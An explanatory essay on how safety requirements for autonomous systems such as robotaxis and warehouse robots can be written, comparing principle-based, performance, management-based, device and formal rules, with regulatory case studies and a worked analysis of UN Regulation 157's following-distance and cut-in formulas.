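# Specifying safety requirements for autonomous systems: stated goals or enforceable mechanisms

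## What a safety requirement can specify

A safety requirement is an obligation on the people who make or run a machine, meant to keep it from hurting anyone. An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a driverless car, a robot or an AI agent, that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Requirements for autonomous systems are harder to write because the writer cannot foresee every choice the system will face, and has to decide how much to fix in advance and how much to leave open.

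*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a cliff to distinguish goal-based from prescriptive regulation. A goal-based rule would be "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff", and a prescriptive rule would be "You shall install a 1 meter high rail at the edge of the cliff". The goal-based rule leaves the landowner free to build a wall, close the path or post a guard. The prescriptive rule allows only a rail, and a landowner who installs one has complied even if a child climbs through it. Penny, Eaton and their two colleagues had air traffic control software in mind. Two of the four worked for the British civil aviation regulator and two for Adelard, a safety consultancy.

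A principle-based requirement, such as a duty to stop people falling, states a goal and leaves the means to the regulated party. A mechanism-based requirement, such as a duty to install a rail, specifies what that party must build, measure or do, so an inspector can find a breach without judging whether the party met the goal. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a paper for the British government, illustrates the difference with motorway driving. Legislators set a limit of 70 miles per hour years in advance, and an officer with a radar gun can enforce it without considering whether 70 was safe in fog. A duty not to drive "faster than is prudent in all the circumstances" instead requires the driver to decide on the road what speed is prudent, and the officer to judge whether the driver kept to it.

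"Mechanism-based" is not a settled legal term. It echoes research on AI agents, such as *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed governance framework that contrasts "principle-based" instruments with "enforceable mechanisms": cryptographically signed logs of what an agent did, sandboxes that limit what it can reach, and escalation to a human. Lawyers and policy writers instead refer to rule-based, prescriptive, design, specification or technology-based requirements.

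The terms for the other side are more confusing. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on safety rules for high-hazard industries, puts "performance-based regulation" in two boxes of its classification, because some professionals use the phrase for measured results and others for compulsory management programmes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives car crash testing as an example of principle-based regulation, although a test with a pass mark leaves little to interpretation. A reader who sees one of these labels in a consultation paper does better to ignore it and look at what the text requires someone to do.

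### Plans, actions and results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify requirements by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. A regulator can intervene when the firm plans, when it acts, or when its actions produce outputs. These outputs include what the firm sells and effects on third parties, such as pollution and injuries.

A technology-based requirement intervenes at the acting stage by naming equipment to use or steps to follow. Despite its name, it covers behaviour as well as hardware, so it can require a firm to inspect a valve every month as well as to fit one. A performance requirement intervenes at the output stage by setting a measurable result and letting the firm choose how to achieve it. For instance, it might limit workers' exposure to a chemical without mentioning ventilation or masks. A management-based requirement intervenes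 at the planning stage by obliging the firm to run a process, such as hazard analysis or audit, that is expected to make work safer.

Compulsory planning is the least familiar of these, and Coglianese and Lazer explain it using food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring processors to make their own plans to prevent contamination. Each processor lists the hazards at every stage after the food enters the plant, finds the points where it can remove or reduce them, and sets a limit for each point. It then decides how often to check each limit and what to do when a reading exceeds it. The department doesn't choose the limits or approve the plan beforehand, but it can examine the plan and the records later. It can hold the processor in violation if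 the plan is inadequate or if contaminated food leaves the plant.

A duty to write a plan does not always include a duty to carry it out. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but it does not require them to follow the plan. A requirement that a robot maker "conduct a hazard analysis" would have the same gap if it did not also require the maker to act on the findings.

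Coglianese and Lazer also apply the scheme to rules for products. A car safety rule, for example, can set a test that the car must pass or require a design feature that the regulator expects to make the car safer. The best approach depends largely on whether the regulator can measure the result and on how similar the regulated firms are.

### Precision, means and language

The stages do not correspond to the split between principles and mechanisms. "Keep exposure low" and a numerical limit on exposure both concern outputs, but only the numerical limit lets an inspector detect a breach with an instrument. Disputes about "principles versus mechanisms" tend to conflate three properties of a requirement that can vary independently: how precise it is, whether it specifies means or ends, and whether it is written in ordinary language or in logic.

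Safety requirements can be more or less precise. Schuett and colleagues give examples for the most capable general-purpose AI models. A law could require that these models be safe and secure. It could require developers to evaluate each model for dangerous capabilities before release, which specifies an action but leaves open which capabilities count and how thoroughly to look for them. Or it could specify the protocol that the evaluation must follow. They add that the right degree of precision may differ between requirements within one regime, so calling a whole regime "principle-based" oversimplifies it.

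A safety requirement can specify a means and still be vague. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises ethics guidelines from a European Commission expert group, which call for human oversight through human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command mechanisms. Roughly, these have a person respectively approve each action, watch and step in if needed, or decide whether to use the system at all. A law that demanded "adequate human oversight" would specify a means, since a robot can be watched and still be unsafe. But "adequate" leaves open whether one tired operator monitoring forty robots would be enough.

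A safety requirement can specify an exact result without specifying how to achieve it. One of the National Academies' examples is a duty to demonstrate that all the occupants of a building can get out within a designated time, which leaves the choice of stairs, doors and alarms to the architect. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists several ways in which such rules differ, including how specific the required outcome is and how close it lies to the regulator's real goal. The National Academies also classify requirements by this closeness, calling a requirement "micro" if it targets one contributor to a harm and "macro" if it targets the harm itself. American vehicle standards for lighting, stability and braking are micro, while a general duty to keep a workplace free from recognised hazards is macro. An outcome can therefore be an end for one person and a means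 for another, as a short stopping distance is for the brake engineer and the passenger.

A formal rule is written in mathematics or logic so that a computer can check recorded or planned behaviour against it. Ordinary language can be just as exact, as in the 70-mile-an-hour limit, and logical notation does not remove vagueness. The formula "for every moment t, Safe(t)" is grammatical, but no computer can evaluate it until somebody has defined "Safe".

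Much current research addresses that definition step. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which language models break legal and safety goals for driving into smaller conditions and translate these into candidate rules in first-order logic, the logic of statements such as "for every car there is a lane". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, which are further from physics, and builds on methods for turning them into consistent formal rules. Someone still has to decide what, say, respect for a patient's privacy requires of a care robot at the bathroom door. Writing that decision in formal notation makes it visible and checkable.

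### Scope, proof and checking

A safety requirement applies under particular conditions, and someone has to check that the system meets it under those conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) in which its makers designed it to work. A driverless taxi's domain might be mapped city streets without snow. A regulator could infer little from its braking there about how it would brake on a snowy mountain pass.

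Under type approval, the European practice for cars, an authority must approve a product type before anyone sells it. Under self-certification, the American practice, the maker declares that the product complies and the authority checks afterwards. The exact wording of a requirement matters more under self-certification, because the maker is the first to judge whether its product complies.

A regulator that sets only a goal has nothing specific to measure, so it usually asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Penny and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For air traffic software, one claim might be that all the evidence comes from the version the supplier delivered, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

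Detailed requirements can also be set outside the law. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Parliament can then keep the statute general while engineers put the numbers in the standard. Schuett and colleagues observe that requirements typically become more specific from legislation to agency regulation to voluntary standards.

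A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system's behaviour against a rule while the system runs, and may block or replace an action. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that robotics engineers enforce such constraints by filtering the robot's commands through them, and often provide a simpler safe behaviour in case the learned one fails. Most legal requirements affect a machine only through the people responsible for it. A monitor acts on the machine directly, within milliseconds if necessary, so it needs a rule it can evaluate.

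### One goal in five forms

The goal "do not hit the car in front" can become any of the following requirements.

| Form | Possible wording | What a checker examines |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The vehicle shall avoid unreasonable risk of striking a vehicle ahead. | How the car drove, and whether that was reasonable |
| Performance level | On a test track, the vehicle shall brake by itself and avoid contact with a slower car ahead, at every speed up to a stated limit. | Test results |
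| Process duty | The maker shall identify the ways in which the vehicle could strike a car ahead, adopt a control for each, and review the controls after any such collision. | Documents, audits, changes to the design |
| Required device | The vehicle shall have a forward-facing sensor and an automatic emergency brake. | The vehicle |
| Formal rule | At every moment, the gap to any car ahead in the same lane shall be at least d. | Logged or planned positions and speeds |

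The plain requirement not to collide is precise in one respect, since two cars either touch or do not. The principle qualifies it with "unreasonable" because no car can always avoid a collision. Another driver may swerve into its lane and brake.

Two of the other forms are both in use in the United States for automatic emergency braking. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily pledged to fit the system, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target, for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. Stellantis, the last to meet it, fitted the system to every vehicle of that weight it built in the year to August 2026. Such a count shows that the system is installed but doesn't measure how well it works.

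A 2024 federal rule sets performance requirements for automatic emergency braking. According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the test requires the system to intervene at up to 90 miles per hour for a moving vehicle ahead and up to 45 for a pedestrian. Intervening doesn't necessarily mean avoiding a collision, so a car that brakes at 90 and still hits the vehicle ahead at a lower speed meets the 90 mph figure. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed moving the rule's deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

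Requirements for specific devices depend on assumptions about who is driving. American rules have long required a brake pedal, which makes sense when a person drives the car. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the government proposed dropping this requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, which must still stop but don't need a pedal to do so.

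A car can meet most of the five requirements and still run into the back of another. It can pass a track test at every speed and fail on a wet road, which the test didn't cover. Its maker can produce an otherwise thorough hazard analysis that omits motorcycles, or fit an emergency brake and tune it badly. The principle is closest to the goal, but the maker may not learn what "unreasonable" meant until a court or regulator decides after a crash.

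The formal rule looks like this in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds over time:

□ (ahead(c) → gap(c) ≥ d(v, w))

The box means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if, then". The letter c stands for any other car, v for the automated car's own speed and w for the speed of c, while d is a function that gives the smallest allowed gap at those speeds. Until someone defines d, the rule is as uninformative as "Safe(t)". A simpler formula, □ (gap(c) > 0), needs no such function because it states the goal itself rather than a means of achieving it, such as keeping one's distance. It would be nearly useless in a runtime monitor that looked only at the present gap, because the monitor would detect a breach only on impact. A monitor that checks the longer formula can act while braking still helps, provided d suits the road and the brakes.

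## Deciding how much detail to put in the requirement

Somebody has to decide what "unreasonable risk" means for a car that follows another car. The regulator can decide beforehand and write down a distance. Or it can leave the decision to the maker, and let an inspector or a court judge the result once the car has been on the road. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed this as an economic choice about timing. He calls a law a rule if officials settle its content before people act, and a standard if they settle it afterwards. (A standard in this legal sense is a vague requirement such as "drive prudently", not the kind of technical document that engineers write.)

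### What a precise rule costs

A precise rule takes a lot of work to write, because the regulator has to study the problem and choose a number it can defend. A standard is easy to write but harder to use, since every firm that wants to obey it has to work out what it demands, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and every official who enforces it has to do the same. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the requirement will be applied, because the regulator drafts a rule only once and the rule saves people a little work each time they apply it.

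Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. After n cases the totals are:

Rule: 100 + n

Standard: 20 + 5n

The rule and the standard cost the same when 80 = 4n, or at 20 cases. The standard is cheaper with 10 cases (70 against 110 for the rule), and the rule is cheaper with 1,000 (1,100 against 5,020 for the standard).

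This calculation assumes that the rule never goes out of date. If new technology forces the regulator to write the rule k times in total, at full cost each time, while the standard's wording stays the same, the rule costs 100k + n and the break-even point moves to 25k − 5 cases. That is 45 cases for two versions and 120 for five. If we ignore the small one-off cost of the standard, a rule that lasts ten years costs less than the standard when people apply it more than 2.5 times a year, while a rule that lasts six months costs less only when they apply it more than 50 times a year.

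Standards can also become cheaper with use, because lawyers can look up the answers once courts have decided a few cases. If the first ten cases cost 5 each and later ones cost 2, the original rule breaks even at 50 cases instead of 20.

Decker points out that Kaplow's comparison also assumes that a regulator writing a rule in advance and a judge applying a standard afterwards would arrive at the same content. Often they would not. A rule written in advance will forbid some harmless conduct and permit some dangerous conduct that nobody foresaw. A ban on crossing a solid line, for example, would leave a driverless car stuck behind a broken-down lorry. If such mistakes add an average cost of e per case, beyond the cost of mistakes people make in applying the standard, the break-even point becomes 80/(4 − e). It doubles to 40 cases when e is 2, and when e reaches 4 the rule never breaks even,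 however often people use it.

None of this determines how complicated the law should be, which Kaplow treats as a separate question. A speed limit can be a single number or a long table covering weather, vehicle weight and time of day. Both are rules because the regulator sets their content in advance.

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, follows other cars for much of every working day, so even an expensive study of following distance would cost almost nothing per application. A mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light is much rarer. A regulator who tried to write a rule for each such event would spend most of the effort on situations that never arose. The economic argument therefore favours a number for following distance and a general duty of care for rare events.

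The argument needs adjusting for machines, because the maker of a robotaxi has to settle much of the car's behaviour in fog beforehand, through its code or its training, while a human driver can wait until the fog comes down to decide what "prudent" means. A vague standard shifts the work of that early decision from the regulator to the makers, each of whom has to do it separately. This strengthens the case for rules where the makers face the same problem and weakens it where each maker's system needs a different answer.

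### Whether firms are alike and results measurable

Coglianese and Lazer also start from costs, but they ask what the regulator can find out. They assume that finding out how to make an operation safe usually costs the firm less than it would cost the government. But the firm may have no reason to spend the money or to share what it learns. The table shows which type of requirement suits each situation.

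| | Result cheap to measure | Result hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms alike, technology stable | Performance requirement or required technology | Required technology |
| Firms varied, or technology changing | Performance requirement | Management-based requirement |

"Alike" refers both to similarity between firms and to similarity within each firm over time. If ten makers use identical equipment today but will all replace it next year, a rule naming that equipment will soon be obsolete. "Measure" includes calculating a quantity reliably from other data, as when an official calculates a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns.

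Compulsory planning fits the bottom right-hand cell, where the regulator can neither name the right equipment nor check the outcome. In food processing, for example, laboratories can test meat for bacteria, but the results may arrive after perishable meat has left the plant, and processors differ so much that no single list of equipment would suit them all. Coglianese and Lazer present these as general considerations, not a formula, and accept that compulsory planning might sometimes work better even where firms are alike. They also note that a regulator can apply the scheme to each part of a problem separately.

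A robotaxi needs different types of requirement for different parts of its design and operation. Makers choose different sensors and change their software often, so a law requiring a particular sensor would suit some of them badly and soon be out of date. A performance requirement is workable for braking because the regulator can measure it on a track. The regulator has no comparable way to measure how well a company tests a software update or supervises the staff who help stranded cars remotely, so a management-based requirement is the better candidate there. Firefighters need to be able to immobilise any company's car without first looking up the model, so a law could reasonably prescribe one method for all companies.

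The same questions have different answers for a warehouse robot that carries shelves to human packers. Emergency stop buttons are familiar and work in much the same way on every machine, so the law can simply require one. An inspector can measure the robot's speed near people and the force with which it touches them, so the law can set numerical limits on both. But warehouses vary. One may have blind corners, while another takes on hundreds of temporary workers before Christmas. Crushing injuries may also be so rare at any one site that years without an accident prove little. For these risks, it is more useful to require the warehouse operator, as well as the robot's maker, to analyse the site's hazards and act on the findings.

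Anyone who chooses a performance requirement must still decide how tightly to specify it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a report on a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers, gives an example from the railways. Under a loose requirement, plants beside the track must not become a fire hazard or block the view, while under a tight one they must stay at least three feet from the track.

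A firm that is free to choose how it meets a safety goal can lose that freedom when it has to prove that it has met the goal. A nuclear plant, for example, may have an overall safety target and full discretion over how to reach it, but it loses much of that discretion if it must demonstrate success with a computer model whose every step the regulator prescribes. A robotaxi maker would face the same constraint if the law set a broad safety goal but required a particular simulator to show compliance.

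### The people on each side

Decker gathers a longer list of considerations, mostly from theory because there was little direct observation. Several concern the character and resources of the firms and the regulator.

Small firms often struggle with requirements stated as goals. They may not employ anyone who can work out which precautions are "reasonably practicable", so they guess or hire a consultant. A 2011 review of British workplace safety law, which Decker summarises, cited estimates that small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large ones. Some consultants sold them paperwork that the law did not require. Robotaxi companies can afford safety engineers and lawyers, but a family firm renting four warehouse robots may prefer a rule that sets the robots' maximum speed.

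A vague duty also leads cautious firms to do more than is useful and reckless ones to bet that nobody will object. Psychological biases may make this worse, since managers tend to overrate their own compliance and regulators who know that a crash happened tend to think the maker should have foreseen it.

The right level of detail also depends on how bad the worst accident could be. A vague duty relies largely on the threat of punishment afterwards, and that threat weakens when the damage could exceed everything the firm owns. Prescriptive rules then have an advantage, because they let an inspector intervene before anything goes wrong. An ordinary collision would not bankrupt a large robotaxi company, but a faulty update sent to every car in the fleet could cause many collisions at once. This is a reason for the law to prescribe how companies release updates, even if it leaves the driving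 itself to a general duty.

The usual argument for goals is that they allow innovation, because a firm that finds a cheaper or safer method can adopt it without waiting for a new rule. Decker adds that a uniform pass mark gives firms no reason to exceed it, and that firms may use their freedom to invent methods that benefit only themselves.

### What happened in other fields

Governments have favored stated goals without proof that they work better. Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, notes that American presidents have told agencies since the early 1990s to specify performance wherever feasible. Yet Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared the costs and benefits of uniform performance standards with those of prescribed means for the same problem. In 2017 Coglianese still described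 the reasons for preferring performance-based regulation as largely theoretical and conjectural. He warned that it can work poorly where regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance adequately, a weakness that Volkswagen exploited with diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. Decker found the same shortage of evidence in a 2015 review and relied on case studies.

In 1995 Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. It went back to a number about three years later, partly because the state's supreme court had struck the law down. Robert King and Cass Sunstein, whose study Decker describes, found little short-term change in how Montanans drove, but more fast and sometimes reckless driving by visitors. They suggested that the state had attracted people who wanted to speed. Police and motorists argued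 at the roadside over what the words meant, and contested cases piled up in the courts. Local people apparently shared an idea of sensible driving that visitors lacked. A company that brings robotaxis to a new city is in the visitors' position, so a regulator cannot rely on the company's engineers to know what local people understand without its being written down.

New Zealand's "leaky buildings" are the standard example used to warn against goal-based requirements. Until 1991, the country regulated construction through so many detailed codes that inspectors picked which provisions to enforce. Parliament replaced the codes with broad objectives, such as protecting health and safety, and let builders choose either the local authority or a private certifier to confirm that a design met the objectives. From the mid-1990s, water leaked into new buildings and rotted their structure. Decker cites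 an estimate of 42,000 affected homes and a cost of $11.3 billion.

Peter May, a political scientist who studied the episode in 2003, blamed weak accountability. Some private certifiers abused their position, and local authorities were reluctant to enforce strictly because they wanted to attract developers. A government review in 2002 also found the objectives incomplete and lacking detail. But the law changed as demand was growing for apartments and for Mediterranean-style houses with plaster finishes, so some of the damage might have happened anyway. May thought the problems would still have arisen under a more prescriptive code, but that somebody would probably have caught them before they became a crisis. His account is therefore better evidence about weak checking than about broad goals. A robotaxi law that stated a broad goal and let makers choose and pay their own assessors would repeat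 the arrangement that failed.

Detailed rules carry risks too. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential inquiry concluded, in Decker's summary, that regulation had produced "rule-following automatons" and that staff training had neglected the principles of reactor safety. An inquiry into one accident cannot show how operators with different training would have behaved. The finding also concerns human operators, whereas a machine is meant to follow its instructions exactly. In a robotaxi company, the equivalent danger is that engineers may come to treat passing the prescribed test as their job and stop asking what else could hit the car.

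John Braithwaite, a criminologist, observed something similar in nursing homes. Most American states applied more than a thousand rules to them, and in Illinois inspectors counted the pictures on the walls. Before an inspection, staff tore pages out of magazines and taped them above the beds. They also wheeled sleeping residents into activity sessions to record them as taking part. "Give us the rules, and we'll play the game", one administrator told him. Australia had replaced its rules with 31 broad outcomes, such as a homelike environment, and Braithwaite judged that its system worked better. The two countries differ in more than their regulations, but the taped-up pictures show how staff can meet a count without achieving its purpose. A rule that counted how often a robotaxi's remote operators acknowledged alerts would similarly encourage them to acknowledge alerts without checking them.

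Management-based requirements have the best quantitative evidence, though it falls well short of proof. Coglianese and Lazer report that after the US Department of Agriculture made meat and poultry processors plan against contamination, it found 10 to 60 per cent less Salmonella, depending on the product. They also report that illness from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. The same reform introduced limits for Salmonella and E. coli, so these improvements cannot be attributed to planning alone. Compliance was also poor. Officials examined 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1 per cent of the total, and found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Inspectors were present at every plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

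Their figures for chemicals are harder to interpret. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal planning rules dates only from 1992. Massachusetts reported that its firms used 41 per cent less of the toxic chemicals covered by its planning law in 1999 than in 1990, and partly credited the law. Emissions fell sharply too, but neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that none of these comparisons controls for other causes.

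Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a stronger design, comparing changes at plants in the fourteen American states that had adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals with changes at plants in other states. Plants under the planning rules cut their toxic releases more and took more steps to prevent pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in the timing and content of states' pollution-prevention programmes, and also concluded that such policies can affect toxic releases. It covers voluntary programmes as well as compulsory ones, so it does not isolate the effect of a duty to plan.

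Research on toxic releases relies on figures that firms report themselves, a weakness that would matter for robots too. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported pollution up or down, depending on whether officials can verify the reports. A warehouse that starts a serious safety programme may record more near-misses simply because people have begun to write them down.

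### Black's paradoxes

Julia Black, a legal scholar who studied Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, argued that principles-based regulation tends to undermine its own aims. Decker describes several paradoxes she identified.

In the compliance paradox, principles give firms freedom, but the firms end up behaving alike because they treat the regulator's guidance as binding or find that the regulator accepts only certain practices. After solicitors in England and Wales moved to broad outcomes in 2011, for example, some read the accompanying illustrations of good behaviour as rules. In the ethical paradox, principles are supposed to make managers take responsibility for doing right, but once compliance becomes a matter of judgement, managers can treat it as one more business risk and calculate what breaking the law would cost. In the trust paradox, principles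 can help regulators and firms trust each other, but they work only if that trust already exists.

Black also observed that a regulator can obscure its principles by explaining them too much. The Financial Services Authority issued so many speeches and policy papers that firms searched each new one for a change of approach. If a regulator harshly punishes breaches of a vague principle, firms demand detailed rules to protect themselves.

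Defenders of principles can answer some of these objections. Braithwaite argued that certainty depends less on exact wording than on assumptions that regulators and firms share, and that a thick rulebook may provide less certainty than a few well-understood principles. An inspector who can choose among a thousand rules is not very predictable either. The compliance paradox leads to uniform behaviour, but this is less of a loss on the road than in finance because pedestrians benefit if every robotaxi yields in the same way.

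The evidence is mixed on whether vague principles tempt firms to cheat. Some accounting research found that people reported less aggressively when the standard was imprecise, perhaps because they feared getting it wrong. But a study of American lenders found that some considered evading a broad principle a reasonable business decision. The size of the penalty and the chance of detection may explain more of the difference than the wording does.

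British workplace safety law offers a practical way to deal with several of the paradoxes. It sets general duties, and the regulator then publishes Approved Codes of Practice that describe acceptable ways to meet them. A firm doesn't have to follow a code, but if it is prosecuted and has not followed the relevant part, the court can find it at fault unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way. For a warehouse robot, a code could set a maximum speed in aisles shared with people. A small operator would adopt that limit. An operator with sensors in the floor could run its robots faster if it could prove that people were just as safe.

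The system has lasted since the 1970s and independent reviewers have broadly approved of it, although Decker's account of its success is based partly on conversations with the regulator that runs it. The main risk is that a firm might look for gaps in the code and, when challenged, claim that it had been relying on the general duty all along. A regulator can limit this by making firms declare and justify any departure from the code beforehand.

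### Vagueness as the price of agreement

Some requirements are vague for political reasons rather than to reduce drafting costs or leave room for innovation. Broad goals move responsibility for failure from the government to firms, and Decker notes that critics of financial regulation thought this was partly why such goals appealed to politicians. Vague words also let people who disagree about the details sign the same text.

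US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase leaves open whether a person must approve each target and how long that person must have to think. An officer who wants a human decision before every shot can accept this wording, and so can one who thinks it is enough for a person to choose when and where to switch on a missile defence system.

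American officials defended the wording in a 2018 paper for international talks in Geneva, arguing that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. This is Kaplow's argument for a standard, applied to varied and unpredictable situations. The economic case for a standard is weaker when situations recur, such as when a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles, because officials could decide in advance what the operator must see and be able to stop.

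International talks on autonomous weapons show how much agreement can depend on leaving details open. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which is imprecise. In 2023 the members asked an expert group to draft elements of an "instrument" for their 2026 review conference, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

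The American directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An auditor can check whether a review took place without knowing what "appropriate" means, but the reviewers still have to decide that for each weapon.

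## Turning a safety goal into a numerical test

A word such as "appropriate" is a particular problem under type approval, because a car maker has to know what the authority will measure before designing the car. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, the first global regulation for approving an automated driving system, starts with words of this kind and translates them into values in metres and seconds.

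*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat stays available to take over. The driver can use the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have the two directions of traffic physically separated. The regulation therefore has to address only a few dangers, most of them other vehicles going the same way.

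Under paragraph 5.1.1, the system must be free of unreasonable risks and "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An engineer cannot test a car against this goal without knowing who is supposed to foresee and prevent the collision. It could be an average motorist, an expert, or a machine that reacts faster than either.

### A fixed following distance

The simplest of the regulation's numbers is the minimum distance to the vehicle in front. Up to 60 km/h it equals the system's own speed multiplied by a time gap:

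d = v × t

The time gap grows with speed and is longer for lorries and buses.

| Speed | Cars and vans | Lorries and buses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s, or 6.7 m | 1.6 s, or 8.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s, or 15.6 m | 2.0 s, or 22.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s, or 26.7 m | 2.4 s, or 40.0 m |

At 60 km/h a car covers 16.67 metres a second, so a gap of 1.6 seconds is 26.7 metres. This includes a margin. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 60 km/h, the leader brakes at 7 m/s², and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.75 seconds (values the regulation uses elsewhere). The follower covers 12.5 metres during the delay and 23.1 metres while braking, and the leader stops in 19.8 metres. The follower therefore needs a gap of 15.8 metres, and with 26.7 metres it stops almost 11 metres short of the leader.

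A computer could not enforce the table by flagging every gap shorter than d, because the gap can shrink without the system causing it, as when another vehicle cuts in or the vehicle ahead slows down. The system must then restore the gap "at the next available opportunity" without "harsh braking", but the regulation doesn't define either phrase numerically. The table also doesn't apply above 60 km/h, where the system must follow the distance rules of the country it is driving in. If those rules require only a "safe" distance, the manufacturer must again interpret a principle.

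### A formula for cut-ins

A car that moves into the lane at close range is a harder case, because the system did not choose the gap. The regulation deals with it through time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. It equals the gap divided by the speed difference. The system must avoid the collision if, at the moment of intrusion,

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

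where v is now the speed difference between the two vehicles. The moment of intrusion comes when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking.

The system needs 0.35 seconds before its brakes take full effect, and in that time the gap shrinks by 0.35v metres. It then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the gap shrinks by another v²/(2 × 6) metres. To avoid contact, the gap has to exceed the sum of these two distances. Dividing that sum by v gives the formula.

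At a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must therefore avoid a car that enters the lane 12 metres ahead, but this formula doesn't require it to avoid one that enters 11 metres ahead. At twice the speed difference, the threshold rises to 2.02 seconds and the gap to just over 40 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

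The assumed delay matters as much as the braking. A longer delay makes the requirement in this formula weaker, even though it looks cautious. If the drafters had allowed 0.75 seconds instead of 0.35, the threshold gap at 10 m/s would have been 15.8 metres instead of 11.8, and the system would not have had to avoid cars that entered between those two distances.

For the duty to apply, the other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the intrusion, and the car must hold its forward speed. The formula therefore doesn't cover a driver who swerves in and then brakes. The UN's own text is the better source for the equation, since at least one law website's copy of the original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) omits it.

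### The careful driver as a computer program

For situations that the formulas do not cover, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Annex 3 of the regulation offers computer models of such a driver for use in testing. An engineer simulates a traffic situation with one of these models driving. If the model avoids a crash, the situation counts as preventable and the real system must avoid a crash too. Otherwise, the situation counts as unpreventable.

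The annex describes two such drivers. The one that dates from the original regulation, here called the careful-driver model, handles a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the neighbouring car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
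4. It reaches its full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², in 0.6 seconds.

At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before this driver brakes. That is nearly all the distance the cut-in formula allows, although timing in the model starts earlier, while the other car is still in its own lane.

The other driver is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which can brake gently in anticipation. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a gap can be, say, 0.3 unsafe. The model first checks whether the neighbouring car's sideways movement puts it on a collision course. It then works out two distances, in which v is its own speed and w the other car's:

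Safe: 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

Unsafe: 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

At the safe distance, the modelled driver can stop with two metres to spare by braking comfortably at 4 m/s², even if the other car brakes at 7 m/s². At the unsafe distance, it needs its maximum braking of 6 m/s². As the gap shrinks from the safe to the unsafe distance, its braking rises in proportion from zero to 4 m/s². A separate measure, for collisions that are already imminent, can raise the braking to 6 m/s².

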